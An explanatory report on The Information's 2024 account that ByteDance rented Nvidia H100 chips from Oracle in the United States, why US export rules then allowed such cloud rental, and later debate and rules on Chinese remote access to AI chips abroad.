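# Reports that ByteDance rented Nvidia H100 chips from Oracle in the United States

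## What was reported about ByteDance and Oracle

On 6 June 2024 the American technology news site The Information published an article by Anissa Gardizy. *China's Nvidia Loophole* reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, was renting Nvidia's best AI chips from Oracle, an American software company that also rents out computers in its data centres. Gardizy's evidence for the rental came from two unnamed people. At the time, the US government barred Nvidia from selling such chips to customers in China. The rental was legal because the chips stayed in the United States and US export rules covered the movement of chips, not their remote use.

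### Chips, controls and cloud rental

Later coverage identified the chip as the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that Nvidia designed for data centres and released in 2022. A GPU does many simple calculations at once, which suits AI training. Training a model means passing huge amounts of text, images or video through a network of numerical weights and adjusting the weights after each pass. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Developers of large models link thousands of H100s and run them for weeks. The same chips can then run the finished model for users.

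In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, began requiring a licence to sell chips in this class to China. The Biden administration feared that China would use advanced AI for military purposes, surveillance or economic advantage, according to Engadget's *TikTok's AI efforts reportedly exploit loopholes to use premium Nvidia chips*. Nvidia responded by designing slower versions for the Chinese market, which it could sell freely until BIS restricted them too in October 2023.

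In June 2023, TechNode (2023), citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, reported that ByteDance had ordered more than $1 billion of Nvidia GPUs that year, close to Nvidia's total commercial GPU sales in China the year before. A year later, the shortage was clear. At the end of June 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu were telling corporate customers with heavy needs to wait in line for their AI services.

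Cloud rental offered a way round the shortage. The provider owns the computers and runs them in its own data centre. The customer's engineers use them over a network, while the chips stay there. TechSpot explained in *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) that a Chinese company barred from buying a leading Nvidia processor could still rent time on one. The price is not prohibitive either. Tom's Hardware later found H100s in the United States from $1.33 an hour for customers who committed to longer terms, or a little under $12,000 per chip for a year of continuous use. That is the cheapest tier, and rates in June 2024 were probably higher.

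### How Oracle came to host TikTok

Oracle and ByteDance were already doing business when Gardizy wrote, as a result of a political dispute over TikTok. In the summer of 2020 President Trump threatened to ban the app over the security of American users' data, and Oracle was among the companies that considered a deal for it. Oracle became TikTok's "trusted technology partner". Data seen by The Information at the time suggested the role could bring Oracle's cloud business more than $1 billion a year, partly by taking business from Google and Amazon, which had been hosting the app.

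The ban never took effect, but Oracle still went on to host TikTok's data. In June 2022 TikTok announced that all its US user data was now stored on Oracle servers in the United States. Martin Peers, writing in The Information, thought the timing was no accident, because BuzzFeed published a story the same day suggesting that ByteDance engineers in China had repeatedly accessed that data.

The wider plan was called Project Texas, after the state where Oracle had its headquarters. Fortune (2026) reported that ByteDance offered to store American data in the United States, set up an independent board and let US officials examine its code. TikTok and Oracle spent several years and billions of dollars on the plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Oracle's Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025).

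By 2024, Oracle had been running computers for a ByteDance company for years and had a commercial reason to sell it more. This makes the reported rental plausible, but it also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because almost every public sign of ByteDance paying Oracle could come from ordinary hosting of the app.

### The claims and their sources

The free part of Gardizy's article covers four Chinese companies in two paragraphs. Engadget and DCD, a data-centre trade publication, summarised further details from the subscriber-only part.

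Gardizy's central claim is that ByteDance "has been renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle for AI computing". He attributed it to two people with knowledge of the arrangement, who could be employees of either company, suppliers or people further removed. The tense implies that the rental was still going on in June 2024. The quoted sentence doesn't name the H100, though most retellings do. Engadget named it, and that identification is safe because no better Nvidia chip was widely available at the time.

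Engadget also wrote that ByteDance was using the servers to train AI models, which is more open to doubt, at least about the scale. "AI computing" would also cover running the models that choose videos for TikTok's American users, which ByteDance had promised to keep on Oracle's machines in any case. Renting chips for that purpose would be a by-product of Project Texas, while renting them to train new models would give ByteDance what the export controls were meant to deny it. Engadget's summary suggests the chips were for training, but it also describes Project Texas as central to the arrangement.

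China Telecom, a large state-owned carrier, had looked for a similar deal with other cloud providers. Gardizy's sources for this were two people who had been involved in the talks, so the sourcing is more direct than it is for ByteDance. They described an attempt, with no sign that it succeeded.

Alibaba and Tencent, which run their own cloud businesses, had talked to Nvidia about obtaining chips for data centres they would operate in the United States. Gardizy attributed this to one person involved in the talks and hedged it with "potentially". Unlike in ByteDance's reported deal with Oracle, Alibaba or Tencent would hold the chips themselves, in the United States, without an American cloud provider as intermediary. Engadget inferred from this that such deals would be harder to stop than ByteDance's.

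According to Engadget, two small American cloud providers refused proposals to give ByteDance and China Telecom access to servers with H100s, because the deals "seemed to go against the spirit" of the US restrictions. Neither DCD nor Engadget named the providers. The refusals are some evidence for the Oracle story, since they show that ByteDance, or someone acting for it, was looking for H100s among US providers. But the two people involved in China Telecom's talks may well have worked for these providers, in which case two of the article's claims rest on the same two witnesses.

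Cloud providers and a former Nvidia employee also told Gardizy that it could be difficult to stop ByteDance from sending models trained in the United States back to its headquarters in China. A trained model is a file of numbers that its owner can copy over a network, so it can leave the United States even if the chips stay there. Project Texas was meant to separate TikTok's US operations from Beijing, but former employees called it "largely cosmetic" and said American staff worked closely with the leadership in China.

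An Nvidia spokesperson said the company supported "new AI data centers in the US", but did not address the talks with Alibaba and Tencent or ByteDance's use of its chips through Oracle. DCD also sent questions to Nvidia. Neither DCD nor Engadget reported an answer from Oracle or ByteDance. Little can be inferred from this about Oracle, because it seldom talks about ByteDance. Later that month, for example, it did not respond when a Bloomberg reporter asked about its revenue from TikTok.

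These accounts leave out how many chips ByteDance rented, what it paid, when the rental began, and which models it trained. The number of chips matters most, because a few hundred H100s would be enough for experiments and for adapting existing models, while training a frontier model in 2024 took many thousands. Without that number, it is unclear whether the rental was a convenience for ByteDance or a substitute for the chips it could not import.

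DCD credited The Information with the first report of the loophole. The 2023 report about ByteDance's billion-dollar order concerned purchases from Nvidia, not rentals in the United States, so it does not confirm The Information's account. Tom's Hardware later wrote, in an article about ByteDance's reported plan to spend $7 billion on access to Nvidia chips, that the United States prohibited ByteDance from using American cloud services. This contradicts The Information's report that the government did not stop Chinese firms from renting chips for use in the United States. ByteDance denied the report of the $7 billion plan, but that denial has no bearing on the Oracle rental.

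### Later support

The best support came a year later from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual data centres and sells its estimates to investors and the industry. In *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, published in June 2025, Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) wrote that they believed ByteDance was Oracle's largest GPU customer and one of the largest GPU users in the world, on a scale comparable with the big American cloud companies. Most of what they described was in Southeast Asia, but they thought ByteDance also had "a few sizeable deals in the US", notably in Northern Virginia.

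Ontiveros and colleagues, who are analysts, presented this as an estimate. They did not say how large the Virginia deals were, when they began or which chips they involved. Still, their work depends on getting such things right, and they were writing to explain Oracle's growth, with no stake in the dispute over export controls. Their account agrees with Gardizy's on the main point, that ByteDance rented GPUs from Oracle inside the United States, and it suggests that the business was substantial by mid-2025. It is unclear whether the deals they meant included the June 2024 rental.

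Oracle's own filings are of limited help. Two weeks after Gardizy's article, the company warned investors about the April 2024 law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or see the app banned. The law would make it unlawful to provide internet hosting to TikTok, and Oracle said its revenue and profits would suffer if it could not quickly reuse the capacity. *Creators aren't the only ones to lose out from potential TikTok ban* (Ford, 2024) quoted an analyst's estimate that TikTok brought Oracle between $480 million and $800 million a year. Oracle's unit for rented computing and storage had sales of about $6.9 billion in the year to May 2024, so TikTok would account for roughly 7 to 12 per cent of them.

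These figures can't show whether ByteDance rented GPUs from Oracle. At the later price of $1.33 an hour per chip, 5,000 H100s would cost about $58 million a year, less than a fifth of the gap between the analyst's low and high estimates. The estimated range would look the same whether Oracle was renting ByteDance a substantial training cluster or only ordinary servers.

Oracle (2025) repeated the warning about TikTok in its annual report for the year to May 2025, again referring to hosting services for the app. A year later, Oracle (2026) dropped TikTok's name from its discussion of sanctions and export controls and warned instead that changing rules on who may use cloud computers or "GPU-enabled services" could limit what it leases to customers in some countries. Elsewhere in the report, it added that trade barriers might prevent it from serving customers because of who owns or controls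 them, not only where they are. The newer wording is more suggestive, since a company with a large Chinese-owned GPU customer would have good reason to write it, but so would any international cloud provider that followed the debate in Washington, and Oracle names no customer in the passage.

That passage no longer named TikTok because the app's ownership had changed. On 22 January 2026 TikTok set up a joint venture, TikTok USDS, to take over its US operations. Outside investors, including Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX, hold 80.1 per cent (MLex, *TikTok sets up USDS joint venture under Trump executive order*, 2026). ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent and is the largest single shareholder (Lv, *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake*, 2026). Companies that ByteDance owns outright still handle some of TikTok's commercial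 business in the United States.

Oracle's customer for hosting the US app is now TikTok USDS, a venture in which ByteDance has a minority stake. Oracle stores American users' data for the venture and acts as its "Trusted Security Partner". ByteDance licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture, which is to retrain it on US user data. Any GPUs that Oracle supplies for the retraining therefore serve TikTok USDS, not ByteDance.

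GPUs on which ByteDance trains its own models have no obvious place in a venture set up to run an American app, and none of the published terms covers them, so ByteDance could have kept renting them in its own name. Oracle has shown no wish to clarify this. In May 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to Oracle's two chief executives, complaining that the company had refused his staff's repeated requests for briefings on its role in the TikTok deal. Markey (2026) asked about source code, retraining and security safeguards, but not about chips rented to ByteDance.

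## Why the rental was legal

US export controls regulate particular acts, and renting out time on a computer is not one of them. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, cover every H100 in an Oracle data centre because all items in the United States are "subject to the EAR". But in *Part 734* (1996), which sets out the scope of the EAR, BIS cautions that an item can be subject to the rules without anyone needing a licence for it. A licence is needed only when someone does something with the item that another provision restricts. For chips, those acts are export, reexport and in-country transfer.

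### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague, BIS also deems this an export to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. "Technology" here means information, such as the details of how to make a chip. This "deemed export" rule has no equivalent for hardware, so a Chinese engineer can use an H100 in California without anyone exporting it.

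BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016) defines a reexport as sending an item from one foreign country to another. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change in who uses an item, or what they use it for, "within the same foreign country". For example, a Malaysian firm makes an in-country transfer when it sells its H100s to another company in Malaysia.

None of this happens to the H100s in Virginia. Shipping them from factories in Taiwan to the United States is not a reexport, because a reexport goes from one foreign country to another. They stay in Virginia once Oracle has installed them, so nobody exports them. If Oracle rents ByteDance a rack of servers that an American bank was using the month before, the end user has arguably changed, but this is not an in-country transfer, because that term covers only transfers within a foreign country.

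### What BIS told cloud providers

On 13 January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about how the rules apply, on "grid and cloud computing" (BIS 2009). (A grid pools scattered computers so that a customer can run a program across them.) BIS wrote that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

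BIS applied the same reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). It said that foreign governments could use certain encryption programs on an American server, even though exporting those programs to them would require a licence, because the user's data travels to the server and back while the program stays there. BIS cautioned that "there may be export of technology in this context". DeButts (2014) counted this as the third BIS opinion in a series on cloud services.

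These opinions solidly support the legality of the Oracle rental, though BIS did not have anything like it in mind. The 2009 inquiry described customers who stored data or ran "pre-determined programs", years before anyone rented thousands of GPUs to train a language model. BIS also warned that different facts might bring different obligations. Still, its reasoning depends only on the provider sending nothing to the customer, which is as true of a large GPU cluster as of a single server.

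Another part of the 2009 opinion does depend on the technology of the time. Some computers had left the United States under a licence exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, even remotely. BIS held that this condition still applied when the computers' new owner used them for cloud services. It exempted clouds that shift work among many machines, where nobody can tell which machine a given user has reached. A company training a large model usually has particular machines to itself, so this exemption would be harder to claim for a GPU cluster. BIS could therefore restrict remote use as a condition of exporting hardware, but it could not impose that condition on chips that never left the country.

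### The same chips in four places

The table compares four arrangements for identical H100s, assuming that nobody involved is on the Entity List (BIS's list of organisations subject to special licence requirements) and that nobody knows of any weapons or military-intelligence use.

| Arrangement | Regulated act | Licence needed in June 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A supplier ships the chips to Beijing | Export or reexport to China | Yes, and BIS would presumably refuse it |
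| (b) A supplier sells the chips to a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore | Export or reexport to Singapore | Yes, because ByteDance has its headquarters in China |
| (c) Oracle installs the chips in Virginia and rents them to ByteDance | None | No |
| (d) A non-Chinese cloud company installs the chips in Malaysia and rents them to ByteDance | Export or reexport to Malaysia | No, on the usual reading at the time |

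In case (a), BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. It did not move to case-by-case review for chips of this class until January 2026, when it issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

Case (b) depends on the headquarters test, which BIS introduced in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force since 17 November 2023. The chips need a licence if the company they are for, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, and it includes China. ByteDance's purchase would therefore still need a licence if it were moved to Singapore.

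In January 2025 BIS moved the test to another section of the EAR as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide chip licensing. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the plan's new requirements, and companies wondered whether the older test still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). On 31 May 2026 BIS said that it did, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS also said in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance covers servers containing the chips as well as the chips themselves. These changes don't affect case (b), because the test was still in its original section in June 2024.

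Under the guidance, the test applies to "all destinations outside the United States", so a ByteDance subsidiary could have bought H100s for a data centre in Virginia without a licence. This explains how Alibaba and Tencent could talk to Nvidia about chips for their own American data centres, as The Information reported. Case (c) was legal because the chips were in the United States, and Oracle's ownership of them made no difference.

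Ownership matters a great deal in case (d). In June 2024, exports to Malaysia did not need a licence on the basis of destination; BIS added that requirement in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The buyer was not Chinese, so the headquarters test did not obviously apply, and the rental was a service of the kind BIS had put outside the EAR in 2009. But unlike Oracle's chips in Virginia, these had to cross a border to reach a foreign data centre. BIS regulates that shipment and could attach a condition to it, so the "no" in the last row is less certain than the one above it.

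### Where the permission stops

A cloud provider can still export something while renting out machines. BIS wrote in 2009 that sending a customer software to access the service is an export if the software is subject to the EAR, though publicly available software is not. The same applies to non-public technical data and help, including manuals, instructions and consulting. This matters more for a large training cluster than for an ordinary server, because the customer may want the provider's engineers to help configure it and fix faults. Freshfields, a law firm, also warns that remote access to controlled technology can amount to an export to the customer's country. Oracle could rent out H100s, but that did not automatically allow its staff to tell ByteDance everything about running them.

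ByteDance was not on the Entity List in June 2024, and a listing would not by itself have forbidden the rental. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities* describes one such listing as a licence requirement for exports, reexports and in-country transfers of all items subject to the EAR. Renting computing power in Virginia involves none of these. The requirement would apply to any software or non-public manual sent with the service, including ordinary items that need no licence for anyone else. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* mentions that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the list, rented access to Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor.

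The firmest limit concerns weapons, and it can apply inside the United States. Section 744.6 of the EAR governs what "U.S. persons" do, whether or not they export anything. In the 2009 opinion, BIS said that a cloud provider would need a licence if it knew its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. By 2024 the section also covered support for foreign military-intelligence bodies. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider can need a licence even if it isn't certain how its service will be used.

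BIS applied these controls to AI in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which it presented as an update to its earlier opinions. An American company may need a licence for any service that helps train a model for a Chinese-headquartered customer if it knows the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS warned companies against deliberately avoiding finding this out. It also said it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training such models, even if they had broken no rule.

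The statement came out eleven months after the Oracle report, but the underlying controls were already in force, and Oracle is a U.S. person. No published account suggests that Oracle knew of any such use by ByteDance. A model for recommending videos or answering questions would not need a licence on this ground. The practical difficulty for BIS is that a provider that cannot see what its customers are running, like the one described in the 2009 inquiry, will seldom acquire the knowledge that triggers the rule.

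### Sending the trained model to China

Copying a trained model's weights from Virginia to a computer in Beijing transmits them out of the United States, so it could be an export even though the rental was not. In June 2024, however, the EAR's control list had no entry for model weights as such, so ByteDance could send them to China without a licence unless the weapons controls or some other restriction applied. If it published the weights for anyone to download, they would generally fall outside the EAR.

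A 2009 BIS opinion gave Oracle additional protection. BIS held that a provider is not normally the "exporter" of data that results from a customer's use of its computers, because the customer gets the main benefit of sending the data abroad. Under the EAR an exporter must be in the United States, so BIS concluded that a foreign customer could not be the exporter either. That left no obvious person to apply for a licence, unless the provider was acting as the customer's agent. If Oracle's customer was an American subsidiary of ByteDance, however, the subsidiary could itself be the exporter.

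The AI Diffusion Rule would have changed this. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* announced a new control on the weights of certain advanced models. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the control covers closed-weight models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run job might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months to reach the threshold. A company renting a few thousand chips could therefore have trained useful models for years without training one that the rule covered.

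For models above the threshold, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* included a "red flag" for cloud providers, a warning sign that a company must look into before going ahead. A provider helping to train such a model for a customer headquartered outside a short list of favoured countries was to ask whether the customer intended to export it. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. Otherwise it risked having aided a violation. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, BIS had in mind providers in the United States training models for the American subsidiaries of foreign companies, which is very close to Oracle's position. But BIS never enforced the control, and in November 2026 it deleted the entry for model weights along with most of the rule.

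### The challenge to this reading

On the day BIS's remote access rule took effect, the Washington law firm Wiley wrote in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls had not until then barred data centres from serving customers in places where the chips themselves would need a licence. Wiley thought the new rule narrowed the traditional position of 2009 and 2014 but did not wholly reverse it.

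Morrison Foerster wrote the same day that the rule contained "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments that gave Chinese-headquartered companies remote access. A provider that relied on the 2009 opinion could face enforcement for business it had thought lawful.

BIS's wording in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) does not settle whether rentals were previously legal. BIS calls the control new and "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the existing ones did not cover rentals. It also gave data centres already supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This looks like a transition period rather than a penalty, which suggests that their business was previously allowed.

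But BIS also restates the headquarters test as covering chips exported, reexported or transferred "for" Chinese-headquartered entities, and the meaning of "for" can determine whether a shipment needs a licence. Suppose a Malaysian operator signs a contract with ByteDance and then orders H100s to fulfil it. On the traditional view, the chips are for the operator, which sells ByteDance a service. One could also argue that the chips were for ByteDance all along, in which case such shipments have needed a licence since November 2023. This argument is hard to reconcile with the 2009 opinion, but it is not absurd, particularly if ByteDance is the only customer and the operator would not have bought the chips without it.

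Almost all of BIS's language concerns data centres abroad. The rule refers to "overseas data centers" and "foreign data centers", and in its press release BIS (2026) described the target as remote computing through data centres "in third countries". BIS uses broader language in the sentence giving existing providers 90 days, which applies to "any data center", and elsewhere in the phrase "wherever located". Neither phrase makes the Oracle rental retroactively unlawful, because the headquarters test applies only outside the United States and a violation would still require an export, reexport or in-country transfer. The chips stayed in Virginia, so none of these occurred. Providers that shipped H100s to Southeast Asia to fill ByteDance's orders have more reason to worry.

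## ByteDance's rentals abroad and the dispute over limits

ByteDance's deals with Oracle in Northern Virginia were probably a small part of its chip rentals. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, judged that ByteDance and Alibaba had apparently trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they used remotely. It thought Chinese companies were probably renting chips in the United States too, but had much less information about those rentals. It said the companies preferred Southeast Asia because the US government has more legal and practical means of gathering intelligence inside its own borders.

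### Plans and working chips

The largest figure for ByteDance's spending abroad, and one of the least certain, comes from The Information. It reported in late 2024 that ByteDance planned to spend as much as $7 billion in 2025 on access to Nvidia chips outside China, out of more than $20 billion for AI infrastructure. ByteDance denied the report. In Tom's Hardware's *ByteDance plans to sidestep U.S. sanctions by renting Nvidia GPUs*, Anton Shilov calculated that $7 billion would rent almost 615,000 H100s for a year at about $1.30 an hour, but he doubted that the Middle East and Asia had that many to rent. If the $7 billion figure was right, it more likely included deposits on longer contracts, or buildings as well as chips.

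In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Aolani Cloud, a company founded in late 2023, was to run about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia for ByteDance's research and development, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H100, and does a little over twice as many calculations a second. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, the order came to 500 racks of 72 chips. Aolani would own them, and the server maker Aivres would supply them. Aivres or Nvidia had reportedly received initial payments, but it was unclear who was funding the project.

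Aolani's existing business was far smaller. It had leased H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, and a spokesperson valued all its hardware at about $100 million, enough to buy perhaps 3,000 H100s with their servers. According to Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips*, Aolani told Reuters that it followed the export rules and that ByteDance would be one of many customers. ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia. It is unclear whether any of these B200s were running in either country by November 2026, when BIS changed the rules.

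The best documented rental is in Norway. Nscale, a British cloud company, did not mention ByteDance in its filings for a US share listing, but a supporting document listed Spring (SG) as a significant customer. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, identified Spring as ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary and reported that it brought in 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Since Nscale was already earning that revenue, ByteDance must have been using working chips and not just reserving future ones. Nscale has since signed more such deals. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) reports that the Financial Times put Nscale's leasing deals with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, at about $3 billion. ByteDance's share of that sum is unclear.

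Oracle's capacity in Southeast Asia is probably much larger than Aolani's or Nscale's, but the evidence of who uses it is weaker. Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that ByteDance was "widely believed" to have most of it, which is more cautious than the "we believe" they used of the Virginia deals. They credited the two companies' partnership with making Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, the second-largest AI hub in the world. Both companies rent space there from DayOne, formerly the international arm of the Chinese data-centre operator GDS. ByteDance is DayOne's largest customer and Oracle its second largest. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (July 2025) reported that Oracle would also be the sole tenant of DayOne plots on the Indonesian island of Batam, with at least 120 megawatts of power.

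The fact that Oracle and ByteDance both rent from DayOne does not show that Oracle's chips serve ByteDance. Oracle had another reason to choose DayOne, which can bring an empty site into full operation in under a year. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) uses satellite and drone images to estimate the computing power of one DayOne campus in Johor. The estimate rises from the equivalent of 34,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 584,000 in October 2026. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown.

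The chips linked to ByteDance by name, either in a filing or by an operator, are in Norway and at Aolani and are together equivalent to fewer than 10,000 H100s. If ByteDance used even half of the Johor campus, through Oracle or anyone else, it would have about thirty times as much computing power. The evidence for most of the chips ByteDance is thought to rent abroad therefore consists of analysts' inferences about who occupies particular buildings.

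### The arguments for limits and for supervised rental

The argument for limits is that if export controls are meant to keep China from training powerful models, the chips' location does not matter. An H100 does the same arithmetic in Johor as in Beijing, and the company that rents it can copy the trained model home over a network. Hanna Dohmen and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had examined the problem in *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023), a year before the Oracle report. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement of a bill to extend export controls to remote access, likewise argues that foreign adversaries can use through the cloud what they may not acquire physically.

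A Chinese company can rent better chips than it could buy. By May 2026 the US government allowed some sales to China of the H200, an improved H100, but reportedly capped them at 75,000 chips per customer, and it barred sales of Blackwell chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that no such cap applied to rented chips, including Blackwells. Renting also suits training especially well, because a company needs many fast chips for a few months and can then run the finished model on slower chips at home.

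Supporters of supervised rental answer that a provider retains control over a chip when it rents it out instead of selling it. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim make this argument in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They proposed that cloud companies check who their large customers are, much as banks do, keep records, and report high-risk cases to the government. Officials could then limit how much computing power a customer gets or suspend its access at any time, which they cannot do with a chip held in China. The customer also cannot resell a rented chip or keep it when relations worsen.

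Egan and Heim also wanted their scheme to close gaps in the export controls. Nvidia's argument is more commercial. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the export rules "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries" by design, and that winning those clouds' business would bring tens of billions of dollars to the United States. The spokesperson said export controls had already given the Chinese market to foreign competitors, and that America must not repeat the mistake across Asia.

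Nvidia was right about the rules as most lawyers then read them. But the supervision it described is much weaker than what Egan and Heim had in mind. Its finance and compliance teams vet a cloud company before it receives chips, but Nvidia learns little from this about what the company's customers later do with them. Nvidia has also been slow to accept closer checks on its direct sales. The US government made a know-your-customer requirement a condition of selling H200s to ByteDance, and Nvidia had not agreed to it by the time of Engadget's report.

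### What a provider can see

Supervised rental works only if the provider can tell what its customer is doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Egan and others, argues that providers already have enough information to estimate how much computing a job has used and to judge whether it is large-scale training or the running of a finished model, without reading the customer's data or code.

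A cloud provider can easily tell how much computing power a customer rents, because it bills for it. Aolani would know that ByteDance had 36,000 B200s and for how long. On a well-run training job, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the abandoned US control on model weights, in about five weeks. The provider has to infer whether the job is training, but training has a recognisable pattern. Thousands of chips run near full power for weeks and constantly exchange results, while the load from a chatbot's users rises and falls with the time of day.

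The purpose of a model is much harder to determine. A language model for a consumer chatbot and one for military planning could look identical in power use and network traffic, but the US controls on weapons and military intelligence depend on this difference in purpose. A customer can also spread its work across providers. ByteDance reportedly rents from Oracle, Aolani and Nscale, each of which sees only its own share. Splitting one very large training run between distant sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange so much data, but experiments and smaller models are easy to divide. Only a government that collected reports from every provider would see the total.

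A provider also needs a reason to act on what it sees, and ByteDance is a valuable customer. Nscale could hardly have cut off the source of 73 per cent of its revenue without endangering itself. Nvidia seems to have recognised this kind of problem. In November 2026 it reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). If Nvidia counted a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance as Chinese, Nscale would have failed that test in 2025. Oracle depends much less on ByteDance, so it is a more credible supervisor than a small cloud company built around one tenant. It is unknown whether Oracle or Aolani monitors ByteDance's work in any of these ways.

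If Carnegie is right that Chinese companies avoid American data centres because the US government can watch them there, then supervision has some effect. But strict supervision in Virginia will catch little if ByteDance can rent the same chips in Johor without that oversight.

### How much rental adds

Nobody outside the companies has a good figure for the total. In May 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* described the amount as unknown, although researchers had a reasonable idea of how many chips China made and bought. In October the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access through foreign data centres could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. That month *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), from the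 Russian trade site ServerNews, cited the South China Morning Post for an estimate equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

The two estimates may well come from the same study. If so, they imply a Chinese total equivalent to about 8.4 million H100s at the end of 2027. Both forecasts predate the November rule, which may have stopped the growth they assume.

Measured by power, ByteDance's data-centre capacity in China is far larger than anything reported abroad. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) measured China's data centres at more than 24 gigawatts and found that one company, which trade coverage identified as ByteDance, leased a fifth of this. That would be almost 5 gigawatts, about ten times the power of the Johor campus. But much of that capacity runs ordinary servers and already trained models, including Doubao,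 ByteDance's chatbot, which has 345 million monthly users.

Rented chips could be a modest share of ByteDance's total capacity and still determine how large a model it can train. ByteDance reportedly spent over $2 billion in 2024 on more than 200,000 H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export controls. By Nvidia's specifications, an H20 does about 15 per cent as many calculations a second as an H100, so the whole purchase matches roughly 30,000 H100s. The 36,000 B200s planned for Malaysia would match more than 80,000. The H20's fast memory narrows the gap for running finished models, but for training, that one rented cluster would outperform all the H20s ByteDance reportedly bought in 2024.

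### Kimi K3 and the review of August 2026

The US government began to study these rentals closely because of Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Its benchmark scores came close to those of the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models. DW said China's lag behind the United States had shrunk from as much as five years to a few months. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of also accessing such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand.

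A few days later, the enforcement arm of BIS started a review, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials were drawing up two lists of countries. One was for countries with black markets that move restricted chips into China. The other was for countries where Chinese companies use the chips remotely, which is an odd task for enforcement staff because remote use was legal. Stanciuc thought it unclear whether BIS had the power to police cloud deals. The Carnegie Endowment had earlier been more confident, writing that BIS could attach conditions to chip exports and had held back, probably because officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat.

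Kimi K3 was weak evidence about the effect of renting chips. The official's accusation covered both smuggled and rented chips, and nobody has shown publicly how much of the training used either. Better methods could also explain part of the result. Moonshot did seek to rent Blackwells in Indonesia, but it scrapped the $150 million deal in November, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

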